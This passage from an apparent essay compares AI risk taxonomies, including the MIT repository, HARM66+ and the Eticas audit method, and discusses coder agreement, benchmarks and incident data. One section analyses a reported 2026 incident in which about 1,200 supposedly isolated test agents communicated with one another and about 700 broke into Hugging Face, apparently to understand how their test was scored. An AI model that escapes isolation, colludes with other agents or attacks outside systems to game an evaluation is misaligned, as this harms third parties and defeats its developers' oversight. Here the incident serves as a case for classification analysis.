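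Their duration ratings also need careful reading. The notes beside them are in a different order from the table's rows, so the row for physical infrastructure has a note about data breaches. Financial or occupational harm comes last in both orders, so its rating is safe to use. It is "short to medium", with a note that systemic exclusion can last longer. The hiring tool could cause such exclusion if every large employer in an industry bought it, because the same woman might then be rejected repeatedly for years instead of once.

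Even when a harm is reversible in principle, someone has to be able to show that it happened. Suppose 4,000 women apply through the biased tool, and 20% of them get interviews, compared with 30% of equally qualified men. At the men's rate, 1,200 women would have had interviews, but only 800 did, so 400 missed out on one because of the bias. Of the 3,200 women who were rejected, the other 2,800 would have been rejected anyway. A woman who knows only that she was rejected has a one-in-eight chance of being among those the bias harmed, so she can't show that it harmed her, even though the women as a group can show that it harmed 400 of them.

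Job applicants can show discrimination only if somebody gives them the interview rates. Weidinger and colleagues note that opaque models make discrimination worse because victims find it harder to seek recourse. The harm that HARM66+ ranks as most reversible could therefore go unrepaired for years. A column for who can detect a harm and who can prove it would be more useful here than dividing the harm into finer categories.

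### Whether a list should begin from an ethical theory

If every list of harms contains value judgments, whoever writes one should be able to defend them. To defend theirs, Khan and Prithula ground their list in eleven ethical theories, so that it doesn't depend on any one. The eleven include utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on total well-being, and deontology, which judges them by whether they respect moral duties.

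For each of their 11 categories, they record whether each theory treats the harm as a direct, indirect or conditional concern, or is neutral about it. They convert these ratings to numbers, apparently 3, 2, 1 and 0, and average them. Physical or medical harm has the highest average, 2.91, and digital and technological harm the lowest, 1.64. They report "strong consensus" for nine categories and "moderate consensus" for the other two, all statistically significant.

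The significance tests add nothing, because no category could have failed them. The published figures match a test of whether the average rating differs from zero, and the table contains no neutral ratings, so every score is at least 1. With eleven scores between 1 and 3, even the least favorable combination gives a p-value below 0.001. The eleven theories also aren't a random sample, and Khan and Prithula appear to have assigned the ratings themselves.

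HARM66+ draws its categories from harms already in the literature and uses ethical theories only to check them. That check removed no categories. Another test in the paper is more informative because it addresses whether any category is redundant. Khan and Prithula removed each category in turn and asked whether some morally important harm could no longer be expressed. The answer was yes every time, though it depends on the judgment of whoever runs the test.

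The theories matter much more for weighing the harms on a list than for compiling it. Suppose the employer finds the 400 women and compensates them fully. On Khan and Prithula's account, a utilitarian would then regard the harm as much less serious, because reversibility matters a great deal to total well-being. A rights-based theorist would still object to the unequal treatment, since paying someone afterwards doesn't undo the violation. A follower of John Rawls would want to know whether the women were among the least advantaged, to whom Rawls gave priority. All three would agree that the case belongs on a list of harms, so the people compiling one can include it without settling the dispute.

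Agreement is harder to find on unusual kinds of victim. HARM66+ counts ecosystems as victims even where no human is affected, as well as dead people whose identities are misused, and it has a class for artificial and alien life. Slattery and colleagues include the welfare of AI systems because nobody can yet confidently rule out that increasingly advanced systems are sentient. Whether these entries are victims at all can depend on the ethical theory, and averaging eleven theories would only hide the disagreement.

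A list therefore need not begin from a theory, but it should specify which kinds of victims it counts and why. A reader who thinks only beings with experiences can be harmed could then set aside the entry on ecosystems, keep the one on floods that drown people, and treat the one on AI welfare as an open question.

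## Events that fit several categories, and what makes a classification usable

A list that specifies exactly whose harm it counts can still be hard to use, because two careful people may put the same event in different categories. Suppose a ministry employs clerks to sort reports of AI accidents. Ideally, its classification would have five properties.

- Exhaustive: every report fits somewhere, so the clerks never have one left over.
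- Mutually exclusive: no report fits in two places.
- One level of abstraction: the categories are all the same kind of thing, such as hazards or harms. A scheme with "hallucination" next to "physical injury" lacks this property.
- Reliable between users: two clerks who work separately choose the same category.
- Testable on a real system: an engineer can turn a category into a measurement of a particular product.

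### Why complete coverage and clean borders conflict

Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day. This puts every harm in exactly one category, but a ministry setting safety priorities would learn nothing from it. More useful categories usually follow familiar subjects such as fraud and misinformation, and real events often fit more than one of them.

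Suppose the ministry starts with those two subjects and receives a report that rival shops' pricing programs settled on high prices without being instructed to. The report fits neither category, so the clerks add "interactions among AI systems". The new category overlaps with fraud, so the next report, about a group of bots that run a scam together, fits both.

The number of possible overlaps grows quickly, because n categories make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Six categories make 15 pairs, 24 make 276, and 314 make 49,141. Most pairs never overlap in practice, but somebody has to write a rule for each pair that does.

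Slattery and colleagues observed this trade-off in the taxonomies they reviewed, and they handled it differently in each of their own. In the Causal Taxonomy, they kept the categories exclusive by adding "other" to each question, which loses information. Of the coded risks, 30% have "other" for intent, and only about half have a definite answer to all three questions.

The categories in the Domain Taxonomy are not mutually exclusive. The taxonomy acknowledges that many risks span several domains, but its coders put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so a user who sees one label per entry can easily miss the overlap. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, adopted the subdomains partly because they are "designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive". The mistake did little damage in that study, since each passage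 in a company's report could have several labels. It would matter more if someone counted the entries in a subdomain and concluded that few documents discuss a risk, when the coders had put many of the relevant entries in other subdomains.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether a taxonomy of incidents can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. The paper adds that taxonomies don't stay exhaustive. A classification of systems by technology made before transformers (the design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other".

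Assigning an incident to every category that fits it partly solves the problem of overlap. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of accidents with AI coding assistants, took this approach while keeping its categories of failure distinct. Doctors do the same when they diagnose one patient with both diabetes and a broken leg.

Another option is to use several taxonomies at once. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database hosts several because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, although nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. They think this variety can be useful, since the taxonomies help answer different questions. They worry more about competing legal definitions of an "incident", because a company's duty to report can depend on which definition applies.

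### AI help with a bioweapon

Suppose a man with some laboratory training uses a language model to help him make a pathogen. In the Domain Taxonomy, this case fits both "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", in the domain on misuse, and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", in the domain on AI system safety. The definitions themselves overlap, since the description of dangerous capabilities includes weapons development and lists malicious people as one possible cause of mass harm from such capabilities.

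Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, needed to separate weapons and cyberattacks from dangerous capabilities because they asked experts to rate all 24 subdomains in a Delphi study, a survey in which anonymous experts see one another's reasons and rate again. They place a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident alike. They concede that the two categories overlap in practice, and that an AI helping to synthesize a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both".

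The rule is easier to apply to a general statement about risk than to an event. The man used AI as a weapon, but a model that can help design a pathogen might also cause harm without a malicious user, for instance by pursuing a goal of its own. So a clerk could choose either category, depending on whether she was classifying the attack or the model's ability.

The ability is a hazard and the attack is an event, so a single case naturally contains both. The toddler's overdose fitted "hallucination" and "bad medical advice" for the same reason. The two categories are at different levels of abstraction, so sharper wording for either wouldn't remove the overlap.

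The overlap also affects priorities. Suppose an expert sees a 6% chance of a catastrophic attack with an AI-designed pathogen, a 3% chance of some other catastrophe from AI weapons, and a 4% chance of some other catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. For simplicity, assume at most one of these can happen. If she includes the pathogen attack in both categories, she will report 9% for weapons and 10% for capabilities. An official who adds the two will get 19%, although the expert believes the total is 13%.

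Forcing every expert to choose one category would correct the total, but experts with identical beliefs might choose different categories. If half of them put the pathogen under weapons and half put it under capabilities, the average scores would be 6% and 7%, and the official couldn't tell that one kind of attack accounts for nearly half of the danger. If the official wants to know how much to spend on preventing such attacks, the survey should include a question about them.

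### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out.

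METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test scored them.

The three questions of the Causal Taxonomy are harder to answer than they look.

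- Entity: the best answer is AI, because the agents decided to attack. A coder could also defend "other", since people designed the test and the barriers that failed.
- Intent: the definition of "intentional" is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and it doesn't specify whose goal. For the agents, the break-in was a step toward a goal, so it was intentional. OpenAI hadn't planned it, so from the company's side it was unintentional.
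- Timing: the agents were under test and not in the hands of end users, so the answer is pre-deployment. A reader might wrongly infer from this label that the trouble stayed inside the laboratory.

The most natural coding is therefore "AI, intentional, pre-deployment". Fewer than 2% of the coded risks in the MIT database have that combination. The most common combination, at 18%, is "human, intentional, post-deployment".

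The Domain Taxonomy offers more choices. Five subdomains fit the known facts at least in part.

| Subdomain | Reason to file the incident there | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | The agents did something their developer didn't want | They may have been pursuing the goal of the test by unacceptable means |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | They were able to break into a real company | This describes an ability, which existed before the attack |
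| Multi-agent risks | Hundreds of them took part together | A break-in by a single agent would also have been serious |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | It was a cyberattack | No human was wielding the agents as a weapon, as the Delphi rule requires |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | The agents gained unauthorized access to a company that hosts AI models | This describes the victim's weakness and leaves out who attacked |

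Five more subdomains could fit, depending on details, which would bring the total to ten of 24. "Compromise of privacy" would apply if the agents saw confidential data. "Lack of transparency or interpretability" would apply if OpenAI was slow to recognize its own agents because it couldn't understand their behavior, rather than because it wasn't watching them closely enough. "Lack of capability or robustness" would apply if a safeguard inside the models failed under unusual conditions. "Competitive dynamics" would require evidence that OpenAI hurried the test because of its rivals, and "Governance failure" evidence that outside oversight was inadequate.

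A clerk who had to choose one category would lose important information either way. If she filed the incident as a cyberattack, a reader of the statistics would probably assume that a criminal was responsible and propose stricter limits on who can use the model. Those limits wouldn't have helped, because the developer was running the agents itself. If she filed it under security vulnerabilities, readers would naturally call for better defenses at companies like Hugging Face and overlook OpenAI's part in the incident.

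Filing the case under conflicting goals comes closest to METR's account of the motive, but a researcher searching for evidence on groups of agents would then miss one of the most relevant cases on record. The clerk could avoid this by recording the parts separately: the hazard (agents able and inclined to break into outside systems), the conditions (failed isolation and many agents), the event (the break-in) and the harm to Hugging Face. If each part had its own label, people with different questions could all find the case.

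Less dramatic incidents raise the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns a single primary failure to each of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. In one, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The paper classifies the detector's unreliability as the primary failure. It lists the lack of a human check before the police responded only as a contributing failure, which its statistics don't count. Yet it also describes the detector's error as ordinary and attributes the severity to the escalation procedure. A school board that relied on the counts would buy a better detector but overlook the need to fix the procedure too.

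### Whether two people choose the same category

A classification with overlapping categories can still be reliable if everyone resolves the overlaps in the same way. Slattery and colleagues report that they have not formally studied whether independent users can reliably categorize new risks with theirs, and they recommend a study with coders from outside their team. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. The team did check agreement when choosing documents, and two people agreed on 21 of 23 in a trial round, but this measured agreement on which papers were relevant, not on how to categorize the risks in them.

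Studies of agreement need to account for chance. If two clerks each put half of 100 reports under misuse and half under malfunction at random, they will agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Clerks who split the reports evenly and agree on 80 of them score (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

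Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two coders. By the usual standard, researchers can draw firm conclusions from alpha values above 0.80 and tentative ones from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

Jiao and colleagues had two people independently code a sample of 150 incidents. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, and kappa was 0.58 for whether to flag an incident for a plausible worst case. The coders agreed least where the boundary between categories is debatable, as with improper and malicious use. The researchers therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional, including their main finding that harm to children occurs most often alongside misuse and failures of governance or deployment, and less often alongside defects in the model. That finding may be more reliable than the 0.67 suggests, because neither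 improper nor malicious use counts as a defect in the model.

When coders can give an event several labels, researchers often measure their agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder chooses "fraud" and another chooses "fraud" and "privacy", the index is 0.5.

*Unmitigated?* comes closest to testing the MIT subdomains. Its human coders read passages from company documents and labeled the risks mentioned in them. The average index of agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the pair of coders. Two people who each chose three labels and had two in common would score 0.5, so the coders often agreed only in part. Company prose is vague, which may have lowered the scores. The study describes the Delphi survey as its companion, so it isn't quite the outside test that Slattery and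 colleagues want.

Coders agree more on narrow technical categories. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted service failures by cause into four categories, such as infrastructure faults and configuration mistakes. When the team relabeled 31 incidents using its rulebook, kappa was 0.89. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders applied a taxonomy of AI security incidents to five cases, with an average Jaccard index of 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. The samples are small and the measures aren't directly comparable, but people plausibly find it easier to agree on what broke than on what kind of damage it did.

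*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the designers of the CSET harm framework wanted to reduce variation between coders but still found this difficult.

High agreement between coders doesn't guarantee a good scheme. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents exactly as the author had, for a kappa of 1. The paper presents this as strong evidence that its six classes are unambiguous, but 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 86%. The two coders also labeled cases of invented legal citations by their consequence (legal liability) and a self-driving car's error by its cause (a gap in the tests). They shared an instinct about when to classify by cause and when by consequence, and a third person without that instinct might sort the same cases differently.

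Language models now do much of this sorting, and their scores need the same care. The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker uses one, and according to its site, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a modest standard if two experts often disagree. The pilot study in the repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used ten incidents, at least one from each of the seven domains. If each incident has one main subdomain, at least 14 of the 24 subdomains had no example.

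Rao and colleagues checked their model against the MIT coding, which they treated as correct. One answer counted as an error concerned the risk from "an ideal system if used for a purpose unintended by its creators". The model chose malicious use, while the MIT coder had chosen AI system safety. A reasonable person could agree with the model, so part of its error rate reflects the ambiguity of the categories.

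Publishing where raters disagree is more useful. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or mark them as out of scope. It reports which pairs of categories the models confused. A taxonomy's maintainers could use such a list to decide which pairs need a written rule to separate them.

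Disagreement about the boundary between two categories can change their ranking. Suppose the ministry has 60 clear malfunctions, 50 clear cases of misuse and 20 cases that could be either. If the clerks count the doubtful cases as misuse, misuse leads by 70 to 60. If they count them as malfunctions, malfunctions lead by 80 to 50. The ministry should publish both sets of totals, because the evidence doesn't determine which category is larger.

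### From a named risk to a grade

Even perfect agreement about a category wouldn't show whether a particular chatbot has the problem. The main criticism in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* is that almost all published taxonomies "stop at the catalog" and don't explain how to turn a named risk into a test, a measurement and a judgment. The paper also argues that taxonomies that mix mechanisms with harms leave an auditor unsure what to measure and what to fix.

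Its three authors work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, keeps most of its testing method private, and benefits if readers conclude that a free catalog isn't enough. The complaint is still largely fair, and the paper supports it with an example that outsiders can follow, the risk that a model leaks personal data.

1. The auditor picks a mechanism. Here it is "disclosure", in which the model receives personal data during use and later reveals it to someone else.
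2. The auditor designs tests of increasing difficulty for the model. In the first, the prompt contains no example of the model revealing such data. The second has one example and the third has three.
3. The auditor measures how often the model reveals the data. The published results for email addresses are 0%, 51% and 84%. They come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, and concern a version of GPT-4 from 2023.
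4. The auditor converts each rate into a severity score, using bands set in advance. The three rates score 1, 4 and 5. The top band starts at 60%.
5. The auditor takes the worst score as the overall result. A 5 becomes grade E, the lowest. The result also gets the label "systemic", because at least two tests scored 3 or higher.

Using the worst score makes sense here because the average disclosure rate of 45% would hide the most important fact: the model's protection held against the simplest request but failed after one example. A company that tested only the simplest request would have reported no leaks.

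The severity score is a less convincing measure of severity because its bands mostly reflect how often the model fails. A model that reveals a company's public contact address in 84% of trials gets the same score as one that just as often reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner.

Eticas starts the top band at 30% instead of 60% for personal data that the model memorized in training, because people may not know that the model has their data. Eticas also acknowledges that a single leak may deserve a higher score in regulated settings. But the grade doesn't include an estimate of how many people a leak would affect or what would happen to them, so the official can't use it to compare leaks with, say, wrong medical doses.

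The paper also states that the leakage risk exactly matches the MIT subdomain on privacy, and that one mapping can supply evidence for seven frameworks. But the MIT subdomain is broader than leakage, because it includes models that correctly infer private facts nobody told them, as when a chatbot works out a user's illness from her questions. A model could pass every test for leaks and still make such inferences.

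Eticas also acknowledges that its figures are a stand-in for a live audit and that its bands are a first attempt. The taxonomy has 70 active risks, but the paper discloses the full calibration for only one of them, and the company has run its whole procedure on examples from just two categories. It has therefore shown that a catalog entry can be turned into a graded test, but outsiders can't yet check how well that works for the rest of the catalog.

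### Benchmarks, and what is easy to test

AIR-Bench 2024 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing AI systems. It checks whether a model refuses requests that fall under Zeng and colleagues' 314 risks. The Eticas paper, from July 2026, names AIR-Bench as one of the two projects that have gone furthest in turning a taxonomy into measurements.

Its main limitation is that it tests a model by itself. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Singapore government's technology agency, points out that a finished product also has instructions, document searches and filters, any of which can make it safer or less safe. The medical chatbot did far less harm in the hospital, where a pharmacist checked prescriptions, than in people's homes, but the model's benchmark score would have been the same in both places.

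AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a system's safety relative to a reference model. A buyer can use the grade to choose between products, but it doesn't show how many people either product will hurt.

Benchmarks also exclude the hard cases by design. Goh and colleagues recommend that every test prompt clearly target a single risk, so that testers know what a failure means. This is good advice for writing a test, but tests written this way don't cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, where several risks occurred together and the combination was the problem.

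The same paper advises organizations to build their working taxonomies around concrete, present-day harms. It argues that existential risk matters for long-term governance but offers limited practical guidance today, while a chatbot that gives unqualified medical advice can hurt someone immediately. The team followed this advice with two government chatbots. Its taxonomy had three main categories (undesirable content, specialized advice and political content), and its benchmark had 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder variants.

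This is reasonable for a team about to release a chatbot, because the team can fix bad medical advice before the release but can't do much about human extinction. But a ministry that used the same list to set priorities for a country would have thousands of measurements of rude or unqualified answers and none of power centralization. A busy official could easily mistake the lack of numbers for a lack of danger.

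Jiao and colleagues give reasons to worry about this even for harms that are already happening. In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls weren't users of the app, so no safeguard that depends on who the user is could have protected them. In another case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A test that scores one reply at a time could miss this kind of danger, because each reply may seem acceptable on its own.

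These cases show that common tests can miss serious harms, but it would take budget data to show that money or research follows the tests. There is also a good argument for starting with what people can measure, since an existing test can reveal a problem and show whether a fix worked. The 51% result, for example, did more to expose a weakness than another category name would have.

One Eticas practice would reduce the danger with little effort. When its taxonomy includes a mechanism that nobody has a test for yet, such as one customer's data leaking to another, Eticas keeps the entry and leaves the slot for the test empty. A ministry could do the same for every category on its list and treat an empty slot as an unknown risk instead of a low one.

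## What the maps include and what they leave out

A ministry can learn of a risk from an empty slot only if the list has a row for that risk, which depends on how someone compiled the list. The MIT database is a useful example because it combines dozens of other lists and its compilers published their rules.

### From 17,288 records to 74 documents

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus (an index of academic papers) and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that mentioned AI and contained both a word such as "risk" or "harm" and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". Including the references they followed up and the first suggestions from experts, they found 17,288 unique records.

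Two reviewers screened 7,945 of these. They used software that learns from each decision and moves likely candidates up the queue, and they stopped when, among other conditions, 50 records in a row were irrelevant. As a check, they had chosen four key papers that the search should find. Because of a bug, one of the four was several thousand places down the queue, and they reached it only after switching to another model. The check was useful, but it doesn't show how many other relevant papers were among the 9,343 records they never screened.

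The collection began with 43 documents, chosen from 91 read in full. By December 2025, it had grown to 74, with 31 more added on people's recommendations. Only 21 of the 74 came from the database search, while 13 came from following citations and 40 from recommendations, so the collection depends a good deal on who knew about the project.

The team then copied out each document's risk categories and subcategories, which produced the 1,725 entries. Categories and subcategories count separately, so a document with the heading "Privacy risks" and the subheading "leaking sensitive information" adds two entries.

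Several of the rules affect what a user can find.

- The documents had to be in English. A list that a ministry published only in Portuguese couldn't get in.
- They had to cover more than one kind of risk, sector or place. This excludes a detailed taxonomy of errors in medical AI, which might well have been the best source on the toddler's overdose. The team suggests that people with a narrow interest use such specialist schemes instead.
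- They had to propose their own classification. A long discussion of somebody else's doesn't count, and neither does a guide to assessing risks.

These rules are sensible for comparing broad schemes. The team added the rule excluding documents on a single kind of risk after registering its review plan, to keep only the most relevant documents. That rule matters a lot for anyone using the database to find neglected subjects.

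### Eight subdomains out of 24

The frameworks cover eight of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of one to 20. The most common subdomains are unfair discrimination (63% of frameworks), cyberattacks and weapons (60%), privacy (56%) and unreliable systems (56%). The least common are AI welfare (3%) and multi-agent risks (7%), which arise when several AI systems interact.

Slattery and colleagues conclude that existing taxonomies are generally partial and may leave significant gaps. A company that uses one of them as its only checklist will probably miss a lot. But average coverage is a weaker measure of the frameworks' quality than it seems, because the team built its 24 subdomains to hold everything in the collection. If three careful teams each wrote about eight subjects, with no overlap, pooling their work would produce 24 subjects, and each team would cover only a third of them.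 A report on how AI affects the environment can be sound without covering fraud.

The score also depends on how finely the measuring scheme divides risks. On average, the same frameworks cover a third of the subdomains but two-thirds of the seven domains. A company could truthfully report either figure, though the higher one makes its coverage sound much better.

Even a framework that covered all 24 subdomains would be complete only relative to the other frameworks.

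### Why a rare mention doesn't mean neglect

Low counts are weak evidence that a subject is neglected, though Slattery and colleagues encourage that inference to some extent. They suggest that new frameworks should give more attention to multi-agent risks and AI welfare, which may still be good advice.

Five frameworks, or 7% of the collection, mention multi-agent risks, and all five date from 2024 or 2025. Of the 11 frameworks dated 2025, three mention them, or 27%. The overall figure is low partly because the collection spans a decade and includes documents written when few people had several AI agents working together. For an official who wants to know what people are overlooking now, the recent documents are a better guide.

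How much attention a risk appears to get also depends on whether frameworks or entries are counted. Competition between developers appears in three times as many frameworks as multi-agent risks do (21% versus 7%), but multi-agent risks account for about three times as many entries (3% versus 1%). One of the five frameworks that include multi-agent risks covers nothing else and divides the subject finely, which probably explains much of the difference.

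The selection rules create a different problem for AI welfare. Slattery's team cites the 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* as a reason for concern, but the report isn't among the 74 documents, so it doesn't count toward the 3%. A risk could be the subject of many specialist reports and still look neglected in a collection of general frameworks.

Even a correct count of mentions wouldn't measure neglect, which depends on how much effort goes into reducing a risk. Many taxonomies can list a risk that few people are working to reduce.

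### Why a frequent mention doesn't mean importance

High counts have similar problems, because the 74 documents aren't independent. Three are versions of the DeepMind scheme. The 2021 and 2022 versions cover the same 13 subdomains, and the 2023 version adds two more. Of the twelve frameworks that mention systems working worse for some groups than for others, three are DeepMind's. The collection also includes two editions of the international AI safety report, and later authors read earlier work.

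The counts don't show how independent the mentions in the database are. Forty independent reports of smoke would be strong evidence of a fire, while one report repeated by 39 other people would be much weaker evidence. Many of the mentions probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

An earlier edition of the database had 967 entries from 43 frameworks, and Rao and colleagues reported the shares for several domains. Adding 31 documents and 758 entries has hardly changed those shares. Malicious use went from 17% of entries to 16%, privacy and security from 12% to 13%, and socioeconomic and environmental harm from 18% to 19%, while human-computer interaction stayed at 7%. The shares would look much the same whether researchers have settled on a stable view of the dangers or keep copying the same headings.

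### The advice and the caveat

The timing figures show how easily a count can turn into a recommendation. Of the coded entries, 13% concern risks before deployment, 62% concern risks after it, and the rest concern both or don't specify. To explain how the database can guide research, Slattery and colleagues give the example that risks people cause before deployment get minimal attention. They also warn that too much focus on the period after deployment could lead people to miss threats from development itself.

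Yet the same paper says that the right distribution would depend on how frequent and severe the risks are, which the review doesn't cover. I think this caveat is right and undercuts the advice. Most people encounter an AI system only after its release, so I would expect most harms to happen then, but the right share for the period before release could be 5% or 40%. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, shows that trouble before deployment can be serious, but one case isn't enough to determine the right share.

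The database doesn't measure how well risks are understood or whether they can be managed, so it doesn't support the paper's boldest claim, that the mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation where risks are well understood and manageable. A risk that 63% of frameworks mention may be familiar but still unsolved.

None of this makes the entries less useful as a checklist, because a product team can use an idea whether it appears in one document or 40.

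### What developers write down

One way to check the frameworks is to compare them with what model developers report. Rao and colleagues collected the 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. A model card is a page that describes what a model does and where it may fail. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section related to risk, and in about 85% of those the section had no substance, usually because the developer had left the template's instructions in place. That leaves 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, with any real information on risk.

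These cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, most of them duplicates. After the team removed the duplicates with the help of a language model and checked the results by hand, 2,863 distinct risks remained. They range from vague ("makes mistakes") to very specific (a bias "toward anime female characters").

The table compares the developers' mentions with the entries in the 2026 edition of the MIT database and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The language model assigned the developers' mentions and the incidents to categories.

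| Domain | Researchers' entries | Developers' mentions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination & toxicity | 14% | 44% | 27% |
| Privacy & security | 13% | 3% | 8% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors & misuse | 16% | 4% | 22% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harm | 19% | under 2% | 4% |
| AI system safety, failures & limitations | 26% | 37% | 24% |

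Developers mostly write about problems they can see while building and testing a model, such as biased outputs and texts too long for it to process. They seldom mention how other people might misuse it. One model card for a video generator lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk but doesn't explain that a fraudster might use those faces.

Discrimination and toxicity is the largest single domain of incidents, and together with failures of AI systems it accounts for 51%. Malicious use and misinformation are the largest share, as Rao and colleagues claim, only if those two categories are combined, for a total of 35%, and the others are counted separately. Their claim that experts overlook misuse is more convincing for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which account for 15% of the incidents but only 5% of researchers' entries.

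### What reaches the news

The AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports, so its counts could mislead an official deciding whether to spend more on fighting fraud. Suppose scams using AI-generated voices take the savings of 10,000 people, and biased hiring software denies jobs to 10,000 others. The scam victims know what happened to them, and editors like their stories, but the rejected applicants usually don't know that the software was at fault. If one scam in 100 makes the news but only one unfair rejection in 2,000 does, the database will have 100 scams and five rejections.

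Leaks of personal information make up 7% of the incidents and attacks on AI systems make up 1%, but researchers gave the two equal weight in the edition that Rao and colleagues used. Researchers may be worrying too much about attacks, or companies may keep quiet about successful ones while people whose data leaks complain in public.

The totals also depend on how cases are collected. The AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit cases, had passed 1,600 by 2026. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to search international news, and it had recorded more than 17,000. Neither count directly measures the amount of harm, and a rise in either could come from more accidents, more journalists or better software.

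Incident records are still the best of these sources for proving that a harm can happen. For example, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, which few people would have put on a list beforehand. The records are much less reliable for showing how often harms happen, and they contain nothing on catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

Rao and colleagues accept that the incident data may reflect media bias, and they call researchers' heavy emphasis on slow social harms forward-looking. That seems fair, but it makes their interpretation hard to disprove, because researchers count as forward-looking when they mention a harm more often than the news does and as having a blind spot when they mention it less often. To tell foresight from error, someone would have to record the researchers' predictions now and check them years later.

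### What people post on Reddit

Many harms never reach a journalist or researcher, but the people who suffer them complain online. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from such complaints. Most of the team works at Google, and a Google language model did most of the sorting.

1. The model screened 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. It kept about 575,000 that seemed to describe a harm from AI or real distress about one.
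2. It summarized each post and extracted short concepts, such as "API token leaks".
3. It merged these into about 43,000 concepts and organized the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
4. It assigned each post to every category that clearly fitted.

The team didn't give the model any existing taxonomy to start from, although its training data presumably included some. When two researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had kept, 35 were about harm from AI. If that rate holds for the whole set, around 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong there. The researchers accepted this because they were more worried about missing new harms, and their filter caught nearly all the relevant posts in the check.

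User frustration is by far the largest category, with 45% of posts, followed by errors and invented facts with 16% and psychological distress with 14%. These shares measure how often people post about each problem, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking of harms. Losing an afternoon to a bad update isn't three times as important as a mental health crisis just because three times as many people post about it.

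The Reddit taxonomy fully covers 13 of the 24 MIT subdomains, partly covers eight and misses three, including AI welfare and the centralization of power. The gaps are partly due to the source, since over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, and hardly anyone experiences the centralization of power as a personal incident. They are also partly due to the third step of the method. The researchers found some posts on the missing subjects but too few to form a category, and a rare but terrible harm would be left out for the same reason.

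Rowe and colleagues also found harms that expert lists leave out or include only within broad categories. The best example is grief over the loss of an AI companion. About 8,500 posts describe it, and they peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. One user wrote about philosophical discussions and unintentional jokes, and said they still sometimes cried from grief.

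A coder using the MIT taxonomy would probably put the loss of a companion chatbot to a shutdown under "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence. The category is broad enough to include this harm, but it suggests the wrong remedy. Someone who worries about dependence might want to make the chatbot less engaging, but people who have already lost a companion would have been better off with advance notice, a gradual shutdown and a copy of their conversations.

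The researchers overstate their case on privacy. They say the MIT taxonomy has a single privacy category while theirs has four, but the MIT taxonomy puts malicious surveillance and attacks on AI systems in separate subdomains. They are right that their scheme is more specific about everyday complaints, such as privacy settings that reset after an update.

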